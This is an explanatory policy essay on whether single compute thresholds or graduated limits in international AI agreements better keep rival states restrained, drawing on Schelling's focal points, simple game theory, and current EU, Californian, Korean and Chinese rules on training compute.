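# Single compute thresholds and graduated limits in international AI agreements: which keeps rivals calmer?

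## What is a compute limit, and what counts as crossing it?

A compute limit is a rule that depends on how much calculation goes into training an AI model. A government can use one domestically to decide which companies face extra duties, and states could use one in an agreement to slow or halt the development of more powerful systems. Such an agreement could set a single number that nobody may exceed, or a graduated limit, with duties that rise in steps, a margin for error and a planned series of responses when something looks wrong. The choice matters most between rivals, because each would be watching the other's data centres and would have to decide what to do if the other appeared to exceed the limit.

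### Training, FLOP and powers of ten

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the model's output improves. Most training has traditionally happened in one long run, called pre-training. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

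A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations in its training run. Chip makers measure speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. Training compute equals the chips' combined speed multiplied by the time they ran.

Compute totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^22 is a 1 followed by 22 zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the total by ten, so 10^24 is a hundred times 10^22. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold roughly every 20 months.

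### Sixteen chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty in which the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities is sixteen Nvidia H100s. The H100 is a data-centre chip that developers have used widely for training. Its theoretical top speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format, so sixteen have a combined top speed of 15,824 trillion, or about 1.58 × 10^16, FLOP per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

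At 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second, reaching 10^22 FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or a little over seven days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about two years.

No real training run goes that fast. Chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and hardware breaks. Engineers use the word utilisation for the share of theoretical speed that ends up as useful arithmetic, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate what training costs. At 50% the sixteen chips need about 15 days for 10^22 and four years for 10^24. At 30% they need 24 days and nearly seven years. Adding chips shortens the time in proportion, at least on paper:

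| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP (full speed / half speed) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days / 15 days | 2 years / 4 years | 200 years / 400 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours / 6 hours | 12 days / 23 days | 3 years / 6 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes / 3 minutes | 3 hours / 6 hours | 12 days / 23 days |

The bottom row shows why a cap on total compute requires monitoring large sites while they run. A small cluster would need years to reach a cap of 10^24, and somebody might well notice in that time. A very large data centre could pass the same cap in an afternoon, and inspectors who arrived the next day would find a finished model.

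### Why count computation at all?

Governments worry about what a model can do, and the amount of arithmetic used to train it is only an indirect measure of that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the draft treaty, would rather limit capabilities directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late. They can, however, estimate the total compute before training starts if they know how many chips the run will use and for how many weeks.

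Heim and Koessler give further reasons for using training compute as the measure. Researchers have found that prediction error falls predictably as training compute increases, a pattern known as scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold excludes small firms. And outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computing power, can check how much a customer used without learning how the model works.

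That last advantage is so far mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the existing rules it reviewed had set up an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate, or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Outside checking is also easiest when the chips are in one large building. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers developers who might spread a run across many smaller sites to avoid registration. Its suggested remedies, including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing, rely more on investigation than on direct measurement.

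The link between compute and capability is also loose, and it weakens over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and believes the recent trend is faster. At a factor of three, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years after an agreement would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began. Heim and Koessler report estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times more training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference, the computation a finished model uses when it answers questions or works on a task.

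For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds only as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. An international cap would rely far more on the number. Flagging a harmless model creates some paperwork under a filter, but under a cap it may lead to an accusation against a foreign government.

### Reporting, approval and prohibition

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value on some measure gets more scrutiny. The definition doesn't specify what happens after someone crosses the threshold, and rules differ greatly on this.

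Under a reporting threshold, the developer must tell an authority about the run but may carry on. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, worked this way. Under an approval threshold, the developer can't start until the authority agrees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system like this, in which only companies that submit to oversight may train potentially risky models. A prohibition threshold bans runs above it, with no approval process. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how states might block all runs above a critical size, an idea it calls a "Compute Pause Button". One agreement can contain all three types. Scher and colleagues would require both a report and approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban runs above 10^24, with room for exceptions such as medical technology.

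The meaning of "crossing" depends on the type of threshold. A company that passes a reporting threshold breaks the rules only if it fails to file the report. A run above a prohibition threshold is itself a breach, even if the company discloses it.

### By accident, by disputed count, on purpose

MIRI argues that compute limits are hard to break by mistake, because developers can calculate in advance how much compute a run will use. This is true for hobbyists, whose runs are far below the proposed limits, but a company that plans a run at 90% of the limit could still exceed it by accident. If a fault forces its engineers to repeat 15% of the work, and the repeated work counts, the total comes to 103.5% of the limit. A state can also break an agreement by accident if a firm on its territory exceeds the limit and the government only learns of it later. The MIRI draft requires a government that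 discovers such a run to report it and halt it.

A disputed count is a different problem, since both sides may be honest. They can agree on which chips ran and for how long but disagree about whether the run crossed the limit. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring training compute, and MIRI still lists the accounting among the unsettled questions. Suppose the limit is 10^22 FLOP and inspectors learn that the sixteen H100s from the earlier example ran for ten days. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.37 × 10^22 FLOP, which is over the limit. The developer's logs show 50% utilisation, which gives 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP and puts the run under it.

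A limit also has to specify which computation counts toward the total. An explanatory passage in the European Union's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data along with pre-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% and, in the largest case they knew of, about 14%. They wrote before developers began using large amounts of computing power for reinforcement learning, so the gap between the two methods has probably grown. Even a modest gap can determine whether a model crosses a limit. A model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training and a tenth as much again afterwards is under a 10^24 limit if only pre-training counts, but over it if later training counts too. Number formats cause a similar problem, because chips work faster on lower-precision numbers and someone has to decide how much a lower-precision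 operation counts. Scher and colleagues propose counting in two ways and using the higher result.

A state can also cross a limit deliberately, by building a secret data centre, filing a false report or splitting a run into pieces that each look small. It has every reason to make this look like one of the innocent cases, and its rival sees much the same evidence either way, perhaps some satellite pictures, a power bill and a number that looks too high. Under the MIRI draft, development that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", by which the draft means AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. This removes a convenient excuse, but it also turns a dispute over accounting into about the most serious charge in the treaty.

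### Sharp limits and graduated ones

A *bright line* is a single, precisely stated limit with very different treatment on each side. With a voting age of eighteen, for example, a person who cannot vote the day before their birthday can vote the next day. A *graduated limit* has duties or penalties that rise in several steps. Many countries punish speeding this way, with a small fine for going slightly too fast, a larger one for going much too fast, and loss of the licence for extreme speeding. A *tier* is one band within a graduated limit, like an income band taxed at a single rate.

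A *buffer zone* is a margin between what the rules routinely allow and the point at which somebody declares a violation. For example, a parking ticket may run out at three o'clock, but the attendant writes no fines until ten past. An *escalation ladder* is a series of responses ordered from mild to severe. A football referee, for example, speaks to the player first, then shows a yellow card, then a red.

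These devices can be combined, and a tiered system still has a precise number at the edge of every tier. The practical difference is how much changes at each edge.

### The position in December 2026

No international cap on AI training is in force. The EU's compute threshold applies in all its member countries, but it triggers duties for developers rather than banning training above a certain size.

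The United States and China have agreed to much less. At a summit in Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

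The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. A cap does not look close. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

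Some of the pressure in the other direction comes from inside the industry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Limits on training compute are one possible tool, and a government that took up the idea would soon have to decide how sharp to make them. Does a sharper limit make conflict more or less likely between two rivals who distrust each other and cannot count compute perfectly?

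## Why would a clear line help rivals hold back?

The best-known argument that a sharp limit keeps rivals calmer comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy. He studied how enemies limit a conflict when they can't negotiate properly, either because they are already fighting or because neither would trust the other's promises. He concluded that they look for a limit so obvious that each side can count on the other to see it too.

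### Agreement without a word

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers a couple who lose each other in a department store. The wife can't simply predict where her husband will go, because he will go wherever he thinks she will go. They need a place that stands out to both of them, such as the lost-and-found counter. Such a place is a *focal point*, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to expect it.

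Schelling tried a series of puzzles on small groups of people, in what he admitted was an unscientific way. When asked to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. In another puzzle, two people each wrote down a claim on $100 and got nothing if their claims added up to more than that. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In the puzzle nearest to war, two commanders each wanted as much of a map as possible but would have to fight if their lines overlapped or left a gap. In each role, 14 players drew their line along the river on the map. The 15 players who ignored the river drew 14 different lines.

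Schelling called bargaining with little or no communication *tacit bargaining*, and he thought focal points still mattered once people could talk. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can credibly stop there. If he drops to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep dropping. Similarly, everyone can see why retreating troops would make a stand at a river. If they gave up the riverbank, it would be unclear where they would stop next.

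A written AI agreement would leave some of this guesswork in place. Each government would still have to predict whether the other would keep its word, and how far it would go if it didn't.

### Gas, the Yalu and the bomb

Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence* applies the idea to war. It argues that a restrained conflict needs "conspicuous stopping places", in a passage reprinted in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). One of his examples is poison gas, which European armies did not use against each other in the Second World War. Their governments had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed its use, but Schelling thought the treaty by itself explained little of this restraint, because only the threat of gas in return enforced it.

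The armies might have settled on limited use, such as gas only against soldiers or only in defence, and Schelling accepted that some such rules might have been fairer. But "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, and the two sides had no way to negotiate the answers, whereas "no gas" needed no explanation. Simplicity may not fully explain the armies' restraint, though. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) remarked that soldiers traditionally despise poison, which would have made them reluctant to use gas under any rule.

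He took a geographical example from the Korean War of 1950–53. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China, even though Chinese aircraft flew from bases on the far side. The Chinese followed a matching rule that raids had to start in North Korea, so their bombers touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to American targets. They also did not attack American bases in Japan. Within these limits, both sides fought as fiercely as the armies of the world wars.

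Schelling reasoned that even a small American incursion across the river would matter, because there was no equally obvious place to stop on the other side. If China had responded mildly, it would have accepted that its territory was open to a gradually widening war. American commanders could see this, so they had to expect a strong reaction. The line at the river helped to contain the war but did not keep China out of it. In Schelling's view, China came in mainly to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea.

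His most important example is the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945. In 1953 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "taboo" on them and wanted to remove it. Two years later President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". But in 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used a nuclear weapon against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order.

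Schelling thought the nineteen years without nuclear use were part of Johnson's reason. Each additional year gives governments more grounds to expect others to hold back, and it lengthens the record that the first user would break. That record is now 81 years long. The Soviet Union was losing a war in Afghanistan in the 1980s, yet Schelling never came across any public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons there.

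Fear of retaliation explains part of that record, as Schelling said of the two superpowers' restraint towards each other. Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan are better evidence for a tradition, because in those wars a nuclear power held back against an enemy without nuclear weapons. But this is only one case, and Schelling conceded that nobody knows whether the tradition would have recovered if President Truman had broken it in Korea. A new cap on AI training would also start with no record of restraint, so it would have to rely on other things in its first years, when governments would trust it least.

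### A game between two states

A simple game makes the argument more exact. Two states each choose to restrain their AI training or race. The table shows one state's payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for that state. The other state has the same payoffs.

| Own choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, so neither has a reason to cheat a rival it trusts. But if a state expects its rival to race, it should race too, because it would get 2 by racing and 0 by restraining alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

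Let p be one state's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, which is when p is above two-thirds. At 60%, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. At 75%, holding back is worth 3 and racing 2.75. The state's preferences are the same in both cases, and only its estimate of what its rival will do has changed.

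A shared line can raise that estimate. Suppose each state thinks there is a 90% chance that the other wants restraint, but the two have never settled what restraint means. If a well-meaning rival has a 30% chance of choosing a limit so loose that it amounts to racing, p is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, and both states race. If a line that both know cuts that chance to 10%, p rises to 81% and both hold back.

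Each state also has to know what the other believes. Say Washington is certain that Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but thinks Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at only 60%. Washington should then expect Beijing to race, and should race itself. Private reassurances about Beijing's wishes would not help, because Washington is already certain of them. A public line can help, because each government can see that the other has seen it.

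All this depends on the payoffs. Suppose the reward for racing alone is 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from holding back for any probability p. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a clear line alone cannot solve it.

Penalties could restore the incentive to hold back. If the rival can impose a penalty of 2 on a state that races alone, the reward for doing so falls from 5 back to 3, and restraint is again the better choice when the chance that the rival will hold back is above two-thirds. If the rival catches only half of all violations, the penalty has to be 4 to have the same effect on average.

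Repeated play can also sustain restraint. A state that breaks a pattern of mutual restraint gains 1 in that round, getting 5 instead of 4. If its rival then races in every later round, the state that broke the pattern loses 2 each time, getting 2 instead of 4. When the chance of a further round is always q, the expected loss is 2q/(1 − q), which exceeds the gain of 1 if q is above one-third. A clear line helps here too, because a state that means to punish violations must be able to recognise them, and its rival must know what will count as one.

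But repeated play restrains rivals only if they expect another round. A government that expected one enormous training run to give it lasting dominance would have little reason to fear what its rival did afterwards. Leaders who think superintelligent AI would escape everyone's control should see little reward in building it first, so the original table roughly describes their choice. Trump's reluctance in September to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead better fits the game with a reward of 5. If that is how he sees it, an agreement would need inspections and penalties as well as a memorable number.

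### Focal points in the laboratory

The argument also assumes that rivals will recognise the same line. Economists have tested this with games in which players earn money by matching each other's answers. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, developed a method for studying how players manage to match. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) explains that experimenters ask people to pick any answer they like, then pay them for guessing what someone else picked. They can compare these answers with those people give when trying to match.

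People can answer a question very differently when they need to match someone else's answer. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an early test by Sugden and co-authors in which people had to name a year and an English city. Many who gave the first answer that came to mind named their birth year or home town. When people earned money for matching an anonymous partner, most chose 1990, which was the current year, and London, because they were looking for answers that a stranger would find too.

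Matching becomes much harder when the players want different things. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, compared games that paid both players equally with games in which each player earned slightly more from a different option. In one game, people tried to choose the same Chicago skyscraper as an imagined partner. They often matched on the one with the more prominent name when payoffs were equal, but frequently failed to match when payoffs were even slightly unequal. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) note that a difference of about 2%, or ten cents on a $5 prize, was enough to make players match less often than if they had chosen at random.

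Schelling's own figures also show that players match less often when the prizes are unequal. With equal prizes, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two players drawn at random would match about 75% of the time. He also tried a version in which heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and tails did the reverse. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other. Schelling emphasised how many of the disadvantaged players went along with the obvious choice, but pairs would have matched only about 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from tossing coins.

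High stakes may not help governments agree on a compute cap. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the prizes and found that larger ones improved coordination on the prominent option when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. A compute cap is closer to the unequal case, because almost any number suits one side better. A low cap, for example, takes more away from the state with the larger data centres.

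Governments do have advantages over these players, who were strangers and could not talk. Governments can make up for a lopsided number with concessions on something else. Isoni and colleagues also think it is too extreme to conclude that focal points work only as tie-breakers.

A 2014 experiment that let players communicate gives some support to the idea that a clear line helps rivals. Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui gave pairs of players 90 seconds to divide up disks worth money on a board. The disks' positions didn't affect the rules, and neither player got any money if both still claimed the same disk at the end. When the layout placed more of the value on the left, the left-hand player earned on average 10% more over 72 matches, according to the American Economic Association. But many pairs spent the time in a standoff over the most valuable disk until one player gave way just before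 the end, which would be a worrying way to settle a limit on AI.

Having several prominent options can make coordination as hard as having none. Gneezy and Rottenstreich offered students $5 for choosing the same card as a partner from a set of three. When the cards named two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the cards named Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, the choices were 33%, 29% and 38%, no better than chance. The students could see that Shanghai was different, since 92% of another group chose it when asked to find the odd one out. But when all three names were famous, most players trying to match a partner did not use that difference.

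Something similar could happen with compute limits. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, the EU's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25, and Biden's revoked executive order used 10^26. A negotiator could defend any of them as the obvious number. Schelling also believed that lasting limits mark a difference in kind, and it isn't clear that any of these thresholds does.

### The historians' objections

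The historian Gavin (2026) criticises Schelling on other grounds in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. In Schelling's idea of nuclear stability, neither superpower could gain by striking first because the other could always hit back. Gavin points out that Schelling was recommending something close to the opposite at the same time. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy in a memo that any nuclear strikes should be used to send the Soviet leadership a message about risk. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, later recalled the obvious problem that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might answer with six, and then the Americans would use twelve.

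Gavin also thinks Schelling and his colleagues misread history. They feared wars that nobody wanted, and took the First World War and Pearl Harbor as warnings about mobilisation timetables and surprise attacks. Gavin writes that most historians today see the war of 1914 as the result of deliberate political choices. In 1941 American leaders knew that their demands made war with Japan very likely, though the location of the attack surprised them. The superpowers eased the dispute over Berlin through a political bargain, in which the United States agreed to keep West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons.

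The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow made a related complaint in *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006). He saw Schelling's work on bargaining as typical of an American habit of relying on technical fixes and military strength where political insight and diplomacy would do better. *War's Logic* (2021) points out, more specifically, that one side can break a tacit agreement without warning, and that the agreement may never have existed.

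Much of this doesn't affect the argument about lines. Gavin criticizes a theory about which weapons make a first strike tempting, and someone could reject that theory and still think the Yalu helped contain the Korean War. If Gavin is right about 1914, the case for a sharp limit is even stronger, because the main worry about such limits is that an accidental crossing could start a conflict neither side wants. A written treaty would also answer part of the doubt in *War's Logic*, since both governments would at least know that an agreement existed.

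Other parts of the criticism do apply. The Berlin memo is a reason to be careful with any plan that requires a rival to interpret a signal correctly under extreme pressure. Gavin's emphasis on politics also matches what happens in the two-state game when the reward for racing alone rises to 5. A line can help governments that already want mutual restraint to trust each other, but it can't make them want it. Gavin notes that both superpowers accepted limits on the number of their weapons in the arms treaties of 1972, then began a more expensive race in quality. States under a compute cap could likewise put their effort into getting more out of each FLOP.

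### A deal made in a crisis

Some people who work on verifying AI agreements argued in 2026 that the United States and China might have to reach a deal in weeks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to enter into force. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days, and Kennedy handled it with about fifteen advisers. A president suddenly alarmed about superintelligence might act more as Kennedy did. On this view, the two governments would first reach a rough interim deal, perhaps with strict rules for data centres above a certain size, and use the following months to negotiate a lasting one. They would check compliance mainly with existing satellites, spies and inspectors.

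If that is right, it favours simple terms, at least at the start. Leaders would need a rule that they could explain over the phone and that their intelligence services could check within days. "No training runs in these twelve buildings" would meet both needs better than a schedule of tiers, each with its own definitions. Schelling pointed out that open-ended negotiation offers too many places to compromise, and that a standard contract helps in marriage and real estate because it leaves less to argue about.

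However, a standard contract can be long if somebody has already written it. Before the Second World War, the Red Cross had worked out rules on prisoners and hospitals that even specified how to mark a hospital roof. In the extracts that Isegoria reprints, Schelling observes that bitter enemies followed these rules to a remarkable extent. One of his puzzles suggests why a ready-made text would have an advantage. Two players had to write down the same letter, and one had proposed R just before the organiser cut off communication. Schelling found that 5 of the 8 people who had made the proposal wrote R, as did 8 of the 9 who had received it.

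So a graduated limit could also work in a crisis if both governments had studied the same draft in advance. Without a shared draft, they would probably adopt whatever number was already available, and that number might be hard to replace later because precedent also creates focal points.

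## Is a number of FLOP the kind of line Schelling had in mind?

Schelling's best examples are differences of kind. An army either uses gas or it doesn't, and a bomber is on one side of the Yalu or the other. A limit of 10^25 FLOP is a point on a smooth scale. Schelling (1980) distrusted limits like that, writing in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the limits rivals observe in war "have to be qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". He wanted any breach to be "an overt and dramatic act", so that whoever committed it would know they were putting every other limit at risk, but exceeding a compute limit by 5% is not very dramatic.

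### Why 10^25 and not 2 × 10^25?

To illustrate the point, Schelling asks, in passages that Isegoria reprints, whether anyone would expect two enemies to respect a weight limit on conventional explosives, whether one ton, ten or fifty. He plainly thought not. Yet everybody sees a difference between a nuclear bomb and the same explosive power in TNT. By about 1960 the United States could make nuclear weapons with smaller yields than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners thought the taboo on nuclear weapons should not apply to them. But "size was no excuse", as Schelling put it in his Nobel lecture, and the taboo applied to the small weapons too.

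A compute cap distinguishes training runs only by size. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a state wants to train a model with twice that. At the recent growth rate of fourfold a year, training compute doubles in six months. The scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, which MIRI cites, implies that doubling the compute lowers a model's prediction error by only about 3%. Nobody can reliably predict what dangerous abilities that 3% would add. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and one reader replied that 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. So no known fact about AI would make a government stop at 10^25 rather than 2 × 10^25.

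A scale of powers of ten also has too many other obvious places to stop. Schelling thought a negotiator could defend even an arbitrary position by asking, "If not here, where?" This works at a river because nobody can name the next obvious place, but on this scale it is always the next power of ten. Rivals respect a limit partly because they fear they won't find another if they lose it, and they have less reason to fear that when a government that breaks a cap of 10^25 FLOP can always offer to respect 10^26.

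### Arbitrary numbers that work

One reply is that Schelling was mainly describing enemies who could not negotiate. He accepted that, with enough time and lawyers, governments could draw a line across Korea almost anywhere. A treaty would state the number, so nobody would have to guess it. This is a good answer for the number itself, but focal points would matter again in any dispute the treaty's text did not settle.

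Round numbers also stand out a little. Schelling asked 41 people to name an amount of money, which they could have if they all named the same one. All but three chose a power of ten, but only 12 chose the most popular amount, $1,000,000. The preference for round numbers narrowed the choice mostly to powers of ten but didn't settle which one, and negotiators would face the same problem.

The most promising reply is that use can turn an arbitrary number into a convention. The 38th parallel is also only a number, which American officers picked off a map in 1945 to separate their occupation zone in Korea from the Soviet one. By 1950 it had been the border for five years. Schelling thought it became a powerful focus for the stalemate in the Korean War, and he accepted that a line of latitude can serve as a focus when nothing more natural is available. But the parallel did not prevent the war,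 and armies crossed it in both directions within the first year.

### What the law has settled so far

If any FLOP figure is becoming a convention, it is 10^26. Biden's executive order used it in 2023. California adopted it in SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, after Trump had revoked the order. South Korea came next, and its choice shows how a precedent spreads. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that officials chose 10^26 with foreign rules in mind, and it cites both California's figure and the EU's.

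| Rule | Figure | Effect of exceeding it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer must notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce serious risks | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer must report serious incidents, and the largest firms must publish safety plans | In force since January 2026 |
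| South Korea's decree | 10^26, plus two other conditions | Developer must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the ministry | In force since January 2026, with most enforcement on hold for at least a year |
| China's TC260 framework | No confirmed figure | No binding duty | Guidance only |
| Great American AI Act | Close to 10^26 | Would mark out the models that the bill regulates | Published as a discussion draft in June 2026 |

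Korea's compute threshold is only one of three conditions that trigger the law's duties. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a system must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a broad and significant effect on fundamental rights. The law firm ZwillGen confirms that all three are required. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the law took effect, the government believed no model anywhere met all three. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says officials will generally defer them during the grace period unless there is serious harm, such as loss of life. The EU's threshold isn't decisive by itself either, because it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut.

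China is the most important gap, since a cap would have to bind it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) states that the framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has a tier for advanced systems near 10^26, but more detailed accounts don't support this. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) describes a system that grades risk by a model's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use, and mentions no FLOP figure. In July 2026 TC260 published a draft standard with five risk levels, open for comment until September 2027, and China Briefing gives no FLOP figure for it either. LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* does mention a proposal to register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", which suggests that Chinese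 officials have at least considered the idea of a threshold.

The Geneva article proposes an international reference band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, building on the apparent agreement. Sundeep Waslekar, whose Strategic Foresight Group developed the proposal, also argued at a Geneva event that countries could agree on this range, according to ICT4Peace. But the top of the band is ten times the bottom, so negotiators would still have to choose a number.

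Even where governments agree on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, crossing it only triggers paperwork, so companies have come to expect that they can train above it if they file the right documents. A treaty that banned training above 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI proposes, would have to overcome this expectation. One reader warned MIRI that politicians would reject its cap because existing laws don't treat models of that size as especially advanced. The reader also suspected that lawmakers had based their thresholds on political feasibility rather than safety analysis, and MIRI agreed. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anybody can download, already exceed MIRI's cap, at an estimated 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

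A limit in FLOP is easier to misread than a rule like "no gas," and the unit still confuses people. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, though it is a total, and an English version of the ministry's own announcement makes the same mistake in one place. A computer that fast would need about 100 billion H100s, or roughly twelve for every person on Earth.

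### One model, six totals

Suppose a treaty sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP and a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations per parameter per token. Here that comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, comfortably under the limit. But the company has done several other things:

- It spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
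- Half of the training text is synthetic, meaning that an older model wrote it. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so an older model with 150 billion parameters used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens.
- Engineers merge the model with a sibling by averaging their parameters. The sibling split off after pre-training and received 4 × 10^24 FLOP of separate training.
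- They also use distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Training the teacher took 8 × 10^24 FLOP.
- In the first year after release, customers generate 100 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP of inference.

| What the count includes | Running total | Under 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^24 | Yes |
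| Writing the synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^25 | No |
| The sibling's separate training | 1.45 × 10^25 | No |
| Training the teacher | 2.25 × 10^25 | No |
| A year of customer use | 4.25 × 10^25 | No |

The first three totals come from existing methods. Heim and Koessler's gives the first, SB 53's the second and the EU's the third, which is over the threshold. The company could therefore follow one of these methods exactly and still be in breach under another.

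None of the disputed items is easy to settle. Leaving out the teacher model's compute would let a developer give a model with a low count abilities that took far more compute to develop, but including it would count the same computation fifty times if the teacher had fifty students. Adding up the compute used to serve customers would make a legal model illegal once it became popular enough. But inference is hard to leave out completely, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is the same process as answering a customer.

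A second company may then train the system further. ZwillGen notes that under South Korea's rules, a business can become responsible for a system by substantially modifying it, for example through fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risks. In an international agreement, the two companies could be in different countries, and each government would prefer to blame the other's company.

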